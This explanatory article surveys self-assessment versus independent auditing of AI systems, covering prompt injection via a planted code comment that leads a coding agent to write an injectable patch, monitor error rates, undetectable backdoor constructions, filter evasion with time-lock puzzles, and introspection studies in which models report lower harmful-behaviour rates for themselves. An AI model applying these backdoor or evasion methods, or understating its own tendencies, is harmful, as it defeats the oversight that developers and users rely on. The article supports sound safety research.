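# Can AI systems assess their own vulnerabilities? Self-assessment and independent auditing

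## What it means for an AI system to be assessed by itself or by others

Assessing an AI system means finding out how it can fail or cause harm, and how easily. In a self-assessment, the system or its developer makes that judgement. In an independent audit, a body that the developer does not own, govern or direct checks the system or the developer against stated claims or criteria. Companies have long tested their own products, but AI is unusual in that a language model can also review code it has just written. Developers, regulators and researchers disagree about how far to trust self-assessments and what outsiders can add.

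A programmer might ask a coding agent, a language model that edits software with little supervision, to fix a bug. A comment in one of the files it opens, apparently from a maintainer of the project, tells contributors to paste whatever a user types straight into a database query. This is a well-known security hole, because it lets users run their own database commands. The agent follows the comment and writes a patch that fixes the bug but opens the hole. Then someone asks the agent whether the patch is safe to merge. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) built test cases much like this one for *Self-Attribution Bias* by planting comments in real software projects.

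AI systems commonly review their own code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an automatic reviewer reads every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and that the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of 377 surveyed engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on coding agents to review what those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey, so the exact share should be treated with some caution.

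### Who can check the patch

The easiest checker to use is the model itself, in the same conversation, where it can see the request, the files and the planted comment. But that comment has already misled it once, and Khullar and colleagues found that models tend to rate a patch as safer when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier work than when they see it without that history.

A fresh copy of the model, shown only the patch, has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. It may not even recognise the patch as its own work. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a controlled study that asked models which code was theirs, found little self-recognition. But the copy has the same training, so if the model never learned that a certain command is dangerous, neither did the copy. Another company's model might have learned it, depending on how much the two companies' data and methods overlap.

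The developer's staff can consult training records, past incidents and other information that a model doing a code review does not see, but they work for the company that wants to release the product. A paid outsider, such as a security firm, sees what the contract allows and probably wants further work from the company. An unpaid outsider, such as an academic, a journalist or a hobbyist testing the public product, has no obligation to the company but usually sees only what any customer sees. A regulator can demand documents where the law allows it, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against relying entirely on governments to have the expertise and agility to use them.

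These seven assessors differ in whether they know enough to find a fault, whether they make the same errors as the system and so miss the same faults, and what they gain or lose by reporting what they find. An assessor that is strong in one respect may be weak in another. A fresh copy of the model has no salary at stake but may still miss the fault. A security engineer at the company may find it quickly, but a manager may then say that the release can't wait.

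### Attacks, and the people who try them first

The planted comment is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material a model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given it. NIST (2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute, calls this the indirect form because the attacker plants text for the model to read instead of prompting it directly. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse. Both exploit a vulnerability, a weakness that can lead a system to break its intended rules, whether through an attack or by chance.

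Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its vulnerabilities. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit group, Bogen (2025) points out that the term covers two different jobs. Testers looking for harms nobody has thought of need variety and freedom to explore, while those checking whether a particular safeguard works need specialist knowledge, and perhaps fixed definitions and a protocol. A company's announcement that it has red-teamed a model doesn't, by itself, specify which of these it did.

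### Misses and false alarms

A monitor is a model or program that reads another system's outputs or actions and flags the risky ones. Suppose a monitor scores five patches for risk from 0 to 10. It gives the two dangerous patches 9 and 4, and the three harmless ones 6, 3 and 1. If the team blocks every patch that scores 5 or more, it stops the dangerous patch scored 9, lets through the dangerous patch scored 4 (a false negative, or miss) and blocks the harmless patch scored 6 (a false positive, or false alarm). Lowering the threshold to 4 catches both dangerous patches but still blocks that harmless one. Raising it to 7 removes the false alarm but still lets through the dangerous patch scored 4.

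AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the monitor's scores without setting a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case as worse than a random good one. The five patches make 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one dangerous and one harmless patch. The monitor orders five pairs correctly and gets the pair scored 4 and 6 wrong, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

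Even a monitor with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous cases are rare. OpenAI has a checker that decides whether a coding agent may act outside its restricted workspace. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, and stopped 90.3% of synthetic requests in which the agent overreached. Apply those rates to 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous. The checker stops about 90 of the dangerous requests and misses 10. It also stops about 89 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so half of its alarms are false. If only 10 of the 10,000 are dangerous, it misses one, and about ten alarms in eleven are false. (One of the two rates comes from real traffic and the other from invented cases, so this is an illustration and no forecast of what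 happens at OpenAI.)

Someone has to decide how likely a finding must be to be right before it is reported. For its code reviewer, OpenAI accepted somewhat more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues write the rule as an expected value: the chance that a finding is right times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. If a real bug would take up 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10, then a comment with probability *p* of being right is worth making when 60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*) is above zero, which happens once *p* passes about 0.21. If the bug would take up 600 minutes instead, the threshold falls to about 0.025. The developer chooses these values, but much of the damage from a security hole may fall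 on people outside the company. A self-assessor's interests can therefore affect the verdict through the choice of threshold, even if nobody hides a finding.

### Testing a model, testing a system, auditing a company

An evaluator, meaning any person or organisation that tests a model or reviews a developer's safety practices, could run a model on its own on a thousand bugs with planted comments and count the unsafe patches. This would test the model but not the whole system, which includes the tools, permissions and filters that also affect what reaches users. GPT-5, a 2025 model, caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when Trębacz and colleagues let it open the whole project and run code than when it read only the changed lines.

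An audit of the company also covers people and procedures: who can overrule the reviewer, whether teams treat a clean review as a guarantee, and how well the company protects the model from theft. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a result about one part as if it applied to the whole. For instance, a company may use a model internally that it never sells, and even a flawless test of its public products would not cover what that model does.

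An evaluator's access to the model limits how deep any of these checks can go. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer does. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Gray-box access lies between the two and might include the model's written reasoning. Developers usually set an outside evaluator's level of access in a private contract.

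### What makes an assessment an audit

People call nearly all of this auditing, but Brundage and colleagues use the word more strictly. They define verification as confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers both. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. It must give other people some assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

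An evaluation can end with a number, but an audit needs something to check against and a conclusion that others can rely on. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists what to check, including whether the system suits its actual use, whether its controls and performance match the claims made about them, and whether it is reviewed by someone inside the company who has enough authority and no direct part in building it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards as well as check claims, because otherwise a developer that claims only to have "thought about safety" would pass.

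Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, thinks this still lumps too much together. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* separates outsiders who generate new facts, for example by trying to get past a company's monitors, from outsiders who analyse evidence, much of it the developer's own. Shlegeris suspects that third parties will generate only a small part of the facts that matter, and says that some papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflate the two jobs. If that is right, most outside review will rest on the developer's measurements, and the auditor's independence will protect the reasoning more than the data.

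Independence comes in degrees. Assessments are usually divided into first-party (the company assesses itself), second-party (the reviewer has a contract with the company) and third-party (the reviewer is more distant from the company). Bogen finds these categories blurry and instead asks who decides which systems and questions are in scope, whether the findings are made public, and whether the assessor wants to keep working with the company. The report distinguishes three levels of independence.

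| Independence | Typical assessors | Strengths | Limits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The developer's own teams and close partners | Early and deep access; candid colleagues; a chance to fix faults before launch | May favour flattering methods, play down bad results or lack the standing to demand changes | In-house risk teams; METR's work with AI developers |
| Medium | Outsiders with a contract or other formal tie | Some access to documents, staff and unreleased products | Hope of future work may soften findings; the company may influence scope or wording | US AI Safety Institute agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic; audits of hiring software |
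| High | Journalists, academics and advocacy groups; reviewers under a legal process | Fewest limits on questions and publication; most public trust | Often confined to the public product, after release | The reviewer of Meta's advertising system under a settlement with the US Justice Department |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, belongs to no AI company, yet it appears in the low row. As of January 2025, METR itself had said that nobody should take its partnerships with developers for meaningful oversight. An assessor can therefore be external to a developer without providing meaningful oversight of it.

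The middle row also covers a wide range of arrangements. The hiring-software company HireVue retained an auditing firm, required readers to accept a legal agreement to see the results, and published a report that does not disclose how far HireVue influenced the wording. Its competitor pymetrics funded academics through a research grant to their university and paid before they delivered results. Pymetrics could not edit their findings, except to protect proprietary information, and the academics made the contract public. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for an apparent conflict of interest.

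### The case for insiders and the case for outsiders

NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) recommends a mix of both. People disagree about which to rely on more, but few argue for using only one.

Insiders can assess a system before release, while outsiders with no tie to the company can usually start only afterwards, when the harm may already have happened. Insiders can also look at everything. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, far more than human auditors could read. A human in the loop is also not automatically the better checker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) draws on a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that kept asking permission to run commands, and researchers slipped in a dangerous command that looked routine. The testers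 caught it 13.6% of the time, and Anthropic's automatic checker caught it 89% of the time. The testers' rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic was measuring its own product against people clicking through prompts, not professional auditors, but the gap is large. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, holds that outside assessment can complement internal safety processes without replacing them. Some companies also argue that a firm that must publish its self-criticism may look less hard for things to criticise, and NTIA takes this argument seriously.

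However much insiders can find, a customer or a regulator also needs a reason to believe what they report. Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own tests. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to sign off in time for a launch, and also groupthink, in which people in a close team stop voicing doubts even without bad faith. They point to testing by the British and American government AI institutes that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release. Outsiders who work with several companies can also compare them.

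An outsider will still miss security holes, often more than an insider would, and the value of a second check depends on whether it misses the same ones as the first. Suppose the developer's own check misses 10 holes in every 100. A second check that also misses 10 in every 100, but independently of the first, would leave about one undetected, while a check with exactly the same blind spots would leave all ten.

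## What mathematical theory says about checking oneself

More checks reduce the number of missed vulnerabilities, but computer scientists have proved that no automatic check can catch every vulnerability in every possible program. People sometimes cite such proofs to argue that an AI system cannot assess itself. Most of the proofs also apply to outside auditors.

### A virus that runs the virus detector

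In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen asked whether one program could recognise every computer virus. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that changes other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly a modified one. If a perfect detector existed, it could read any program and correctly label it "virus" or "not a virus". Someone could then write a program that runs this detector on its own code, infects nothing if the answer is "virus", and infects other programs if the answer is "not a virus". The detector would be wrong either way, so a perfect detector can't exist.

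The argument allows for good detectors. One of Cohen's sample viruses begins with the line 1234567, and a program that looks for that line catches it every time. An attacker who learns this can change the line to 123456 and escape. Because some detector can catch any given virus but none can catch them all, Cohen was willing to accept a detector that flags some harmless programs and misses some viruses. An outside auditor's detector fails on a virus built to evade it, just as the developer's own would.

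### Any question about what a program will do

In 1951, Henry Rice proved a more general result, now called Rice's theorem. No algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. "Behaviour" here means what the program does when it runs. Questions about its text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, are easy.

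The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this idea to an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each may run. Suppose programs are forbidden to open a safe. For any program M, the assistant can write a new program that runs M without any visible effect and opens the safe if M stops. The new program breaks the rule exactly when M stops. A gatekeeper that always judged such programs correctly could therefore be used to tell, for every M, whether it stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. The same proof works for almost any other forbidden behaviour.

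Such a program can look ordinary. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program will never open the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the safe will not open during any test of realistic length.

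If a program opens the safe, anyone who runs it for long enough will see this happen and can prove it to others. But a thousand steps without opening the safe don't prove that the next step won't open it. Similarly, a red team can prove that a vulnerability exists by exploiting it, but no number of failed attacks proves that the next one will fail. Pérez-Acle shows that for some rules, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", no general method can confirm all the violations either, because a program that will never answer looks the same as a slow one.

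Adding more rules doesn't close the gap. For any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rules fail to approve and that is only slightly longer than the code that checks them. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit from the amount of information in the cases to be judged. This limit holds no matter how much computing power the verifier has.

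Real programs run on finite machines for limited times, which changes the mathematics. A gatekeeper can find out whether a program opens the safe within an hour by running it in isolation for an hour. But no gatekeeper can always get the right answer much sooner, because a program can run the gatekeeper's test on itself and then do the opposite of what the test predicts in the time left. Pérez-Acle also proves that "a checker cannot be smaller than the plans it judges" if it is to be right about all of them. This gives a slight edge to an outsider with more memory than the system under review, but the edge is theoretical because the checking time can grow like 2^*m* for programs with *m* bits of memory. At 300 bits, that is already about 10⁹⁰ steps.

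### Systems that vouch for themselves

Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem are closer to self-assessment in the everyday sense. Both concern formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

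By Löb's theorem, if a proof system S proves "if A has a proof in S, then A is true" for some statement A, then S already proves A. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a proof system being able to trust itself only about things it already knows. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as the special case where A is "0 = 1". The sentence "if 0 = 1 has a proof in S, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 has no proof in S", which is the claim that S is consistent. So if S proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

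Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI in "Tiling Agents" (2013). According to LessWrong's *Tiling agents*, an agent "tiles" when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. Suppose an agent that acts only when it has proved an action safe is considering building a successor with the same axioms and rule. To approve the successor, the agent would have to reason that the successor will do only what the successor has proved safe, and that whatever the successor has proved safe is safe. Löb's theorem blocks the second step for every action whose safety the first agent hasn't already proved. This is called the Löbian obstacle, and it matters because the successor is useful for working out things that the first agent hasn't.

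The problem comes from shared axioms, so it also arises when one agent checks another. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows that an agent reasoning in a formal system S cannot prove that it should trust a different agent that also reasons in S, even if it knows for certain that the other makes no mistakes in applying S. A separate organisation that relies on the same axioms therefore has the same problem. An outsider with stronger axioms can sometimes prove that S is consistent, but then someone has to justify the stronger axioms.

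Even if a system proved its own consistency, the proof would give us little reason to trust it. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including the statement that it is consistent, so it could produce the same result.

The sources seem to suggest that little of this applies directly to a language model reviewing a patch, because such a model makes fallible judgements and does not derive theorems from fixed axioms.

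*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies Löb's theorem to generative models and rules out only unrestricted self-verification. The theorem has no bearing on a model's accuracy, such as being right about 90% of patches.

Researchers have also tried to work around the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) seeks axioms from which Löb's theorem doesn't follow. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces certainty with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Capping the length of proofs is not enough on its own, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

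### Tools that hide their own corruption

A compiler is a program that turns the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes how to corrupt one without leaving a trace in its source code. When the altered compiler compiles the program that handles logins, it adds a secret way in for the attacker. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both behaviors to that version. The attacker can then delete the alterations from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but rebuilding the compiler from that clean source with the existing compiler will produce another corrupted one.

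Cohen suggested writing a new compiler and login program so different from the originals that the corrupted compiler can't recognise them, then using the new compiler to rebuild the old one. This works because the new compiler doesn't derive from the corrupted one, so even an employee could use it to remove the backdoor. An outside auditor who rebuilds everything with the corrupted compiler learns nothing. Likewise, an outside auditor who checks a model with a copy of that model may miss the same problems the model misses.

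Thompson's corrupted compiler was apparently real. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi, a bug in the disguise made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Someone in another department noticed the growth and rebuilt the compiler from a lower-level version. Thompson himself concluded, "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software."

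### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by changing a few details of the application. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that the bank may have no practical way to detect the backdoor.

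Their first method works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. A secret key produces signatures, and a public key checks them. The company adds a component that treats part of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature and overrides the decision if the signature is valid. A bank with black-box access would have to forge a signature to see anything odd. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If the bank could inspect the model's workings, it might notice the extra component, but it still couldn't produce an input that triggers it. The model couldn't either, because it contains only the public key.

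The second method survives white-box inspection, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for simple networks with one hidden layer. In one of these, the decision is the sign of a sum of terms *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)), where *x* is the application. The vectors *gᵢ* and shifts *bᵢ* are random, and training sets only the weights *wᵢ*. A dishonest trainer can pick the vectors so that, for a secret vector *k*, every *gᵢ*·*k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the application then shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which flips its sign. The sum changes sign too, so a rejection becomes an approval. Without *k*, efficiently telling these vectors from ordinary random ones would mean solving problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, that cryptographers believe to be hard. A second version, for another kind of one-layer network, relies on the assumed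 difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in random data.

This theorem puts an outside auditor at a disadvantage, because even with all the weights and training data, the auditor does not know what the person who planted the backdoor knows, and that person has the best reason to keep quiet. Honest colleagues are no better placed than the auditor, because the attacker tampers only with the source of random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest supervising the training, with random numbers supplied by the client or by several independent servers. Another option is to add noise to each input and average the results, which removes the effect of small changes but fails if the attacker can make larger ones.

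Two papers from 2026 have opposite implications for this result. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends it to some networks with many layers. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, and the altered models are statistically so close to models without the backdoor that even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. The method requires that the network's first layer consist of fixed random numbers and that the later layers not stretch or shrink differences too much. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 cosine construction: someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

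Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only tamper with the labels on training examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attack fails. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and also resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor may have none.

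### Filters with less computing power than the model

Companies often place a small, fast filter in front of a large model to block harmful requests. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no such filter can work if it runs much faster than the model.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of work to solve. One kind is solved by squaring a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a number *n*. If the starting number is 2 and *n* is 77, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of these steps. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. With enormous primes and a very large number of squarings, only the person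 who chose the primes has this shortcut. In the proof, that person uses the puzzle's answer to encrypt a harmful request and disguises the result as an innocent prompt. The model can run long enough to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter can't.

Ordinary language models don't solve such puzzles whenever they read a prompt, and Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived. But they argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016. How trained filters perform against real attackers is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

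Of all these results, this one gives the most support to checking from the inside. Its limit applies only to a filter that has less computing power than the model and can't see the model's internals. A check with the model's own resources avoids that limit, but someone must then explain why the check is more trustworthy than the model. A second theorem about filtering outputs is more restrictive, because it covers filters that run for longer than the model, in a setting where an answer's harm becomes apparent only after the answer is used.

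### What carries over to real AI systems

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws the broadest conclusion from this kind of mathematics in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that no algorithm can certify that a fully general AI is safe and will stay safe as it modifies itself. On this view, adding a supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit such a system would be just as general and would need its own supervisor. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) likewise uses programs that refer to their own code to study agents that must verify a change to themselves before making it.

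Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers can avoid the problem by building only systems that are finite and guaranteed to stop, since every case can then be checked in principle. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that this works for a single fixed system but objects that a guarantee must also cover whatever the system turns into next. For a language model whose weights no longer change, Melo and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument in principle, but in practice there are far too many cases to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 fragments. Gumbau Mezquita's objection applies more to an agent that keeps notes, installs tools or helps to train its successor.

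The argument about supervisors also assumes that a supervisor must always be right about every system. An auditor who finds most of the serious faults in one system doesn't meet that standard but is still useful.

The kind of failure these theorems describe may also be rare unless someone tries to cause it. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that a short test usually gave the right verdict. But attackers look for the cases that a checker gets wrong rather than writing programs at random, so the worst case matters more in security than its frequency would suggest.

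A gatekeeper can still give a firm guarantee if it may reject programs it can't verify. For example, it might require a coding agent to submit, with each program, a proof that the program never writes to a certain database. Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it is quick, and anyone can repeat the check, so it matters much less whether the developer or an auditor does it first. The drawback is that some safe programs get rejected. The method also works only for rules that can be stated exactly, which excludes "don't help with anything harmful."

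## Experiments on models judging themselves

The theorems rule out a self-assessment that is always right, but they don't establish how often a language model is right about itself. Researchers have tried to measure this by asking models about their answers, habits and internal activations. A model can do well on questions about one of these and badly on questions about another.

### Knowing whether an answer is right

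Suppose a model answers a hundred trivia questions and gives the probability that each answer is right. The model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it rates 70% likely are right, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated model may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gets 35 answers right and assigns 35% to all hundred, it is perfectly calibrated. But its probabilities don't help anyone find the 65 wrong answers, and its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

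*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if they saw the lettered options before choosing. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made them less accurate and less calibrated. For open-ended questions, the researchers had models write an answer and then estimate how likely it was to be true. These estimates helped separate right answers from wrong ones in trivia, arithmetic and code, although models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. The estimates improved when models were shown several other answers they had given to the same question.

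Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before trying it. A model trained on trivia could partly sort mathematics and coding questions into those it could answer and those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on the new subjects. It may also have learned which questions are hard for everyone rather than what it knew itself. To check this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each predicted its own knowledge somewhat better than the other's.

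Coding tasks are closer to the work that companies now give to agents. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their chance of success on 1,140 short Python tasks before they attempted them. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. In a second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row. It gained a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure, and it had an even chance of being able to do each job. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the offers and made a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along. (Barkan and colleagues point out that better foresight would also help an agent carrying out a cyberattack, because failed actions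 can give it away.)

A model can score well on such a test for a trivial reason. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examined a small agent that reported its confidence at every step of a simulated task. Its AUROC across all steps was about 0.78, but before the first step, when set to give its most likely response, it reported exactly 50% confidence on every task. Because successful and failed attempts differ in length, a formula that only counts steps can match or beat a real confidence signal when all the steps are pooled.

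### Predicting one's own behaviour

Whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) therefore asked models about their own behaviour. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers then gave the model the phrase in a separate conversation to see what it wrote.

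Before they were trained to predict their own behaviour, models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained each model to predict another. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, did so 31.8% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour correctly 36.6% of the time, well below GPT-4o's own 49.4%. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions partly changed too, with 35.4% matching the new behaviour and 21.7% matching the old.

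This is evidence of self-knowledge, but the trained models still got about half of these simple questions wrong. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers, which is much closer to a vulnerability. Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time. Models also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models silently work out the answer and then report the property they were asked about. That would only be possible for short answers, which a developer can check by running the model.

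*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model's ability to predict itself better than another model can doesn't prove introspection, since the two may simply have learned from different data or in different ways. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict each other as well as themselves, which rules out one model simply being the better predictor, but each may still find patterns like its own easier to learn. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), by contrast, uses a benchmark designed to exclude inference from outside and finds that frontier models do have privileged access to their own behaviour, although the ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks.

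A safety team would usually want to know about broader tendencies, such as how often a model lies under pressure or misuses a tool. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether twelve model configurations from six companies could predict their own tendencies on nine sets of evaluations. One evaluation measured, for each exam subject, how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back. The model then had to predict those rates, and Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

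The table gives average correlations between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 0 means the predictions don't help identify which situations are riskier, and 1 means predicted and measured rates rise and fall together exactly.

| Source of the prediction | Information supplied | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself | Its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
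| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same results | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | No questions to any model | 0.53 |

Asking the model about itself was never the best option. Models differed a great deal in some of these behaviours, especially in how they followed policies while using tools, so there were differences to describe. But their answers mostly described AI assistants in general. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones, though the uncertainty leaves room for a small improvement.

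Asking about "you" did change the answers on harmful behaviours, where models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar couldn't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, but either way, a model's assurance that it would not do something is weak evidence. A developer who can't run a test would do better to show the model the situation and ask what a capable AI agent would do.

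Models may be better at describing a habit that was deliberately trained into them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without training them to describe it. A model trained on insecure code could then state, "The code I write is insecure." Developers would want reports like this, but Betley and colleagues knew which habit they had planted, while a developer looking for an unknown vulnerability may not know what to ask about.

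When Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on a record of its own behaviour, the models got better at predicting themselves on the kind of question used in training. But the training also changed how they behaved, so they were then partly describing what they used to do.

### Noticing a change inside the network

In another group of experiments, researchers alter a model's activations and test whether it detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports work begun at Anthropic in 2025. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it talked about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, added those numbers to its activations, and asked whether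 it detected anything.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected word, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4.1, which performed best along with Opus 4, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and location. In 100 trials with no injection, the publicly available Claude models never claimed to have found one. A report of an injection from these models was therefore some evidence that one had occurred, but a denial was very little evidence that none had. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

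Explaining the set-up in advance made a large difference. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model appeared to notice the injected concept in 2 of 50 responses. Macar and colleagues later found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. The ability was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant it had been trained to be, which suggests it comes largely from the later stages of training.

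Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, propose a simpler explanation: the models may notice that something is odd without knowing that anyone has touched their activations. They tested this by adding trials in which an ordinary prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the pattern Lindsey found, but they also frequently reported an injected thought in the new trials, where there was none. Even when given a choice between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the difference.

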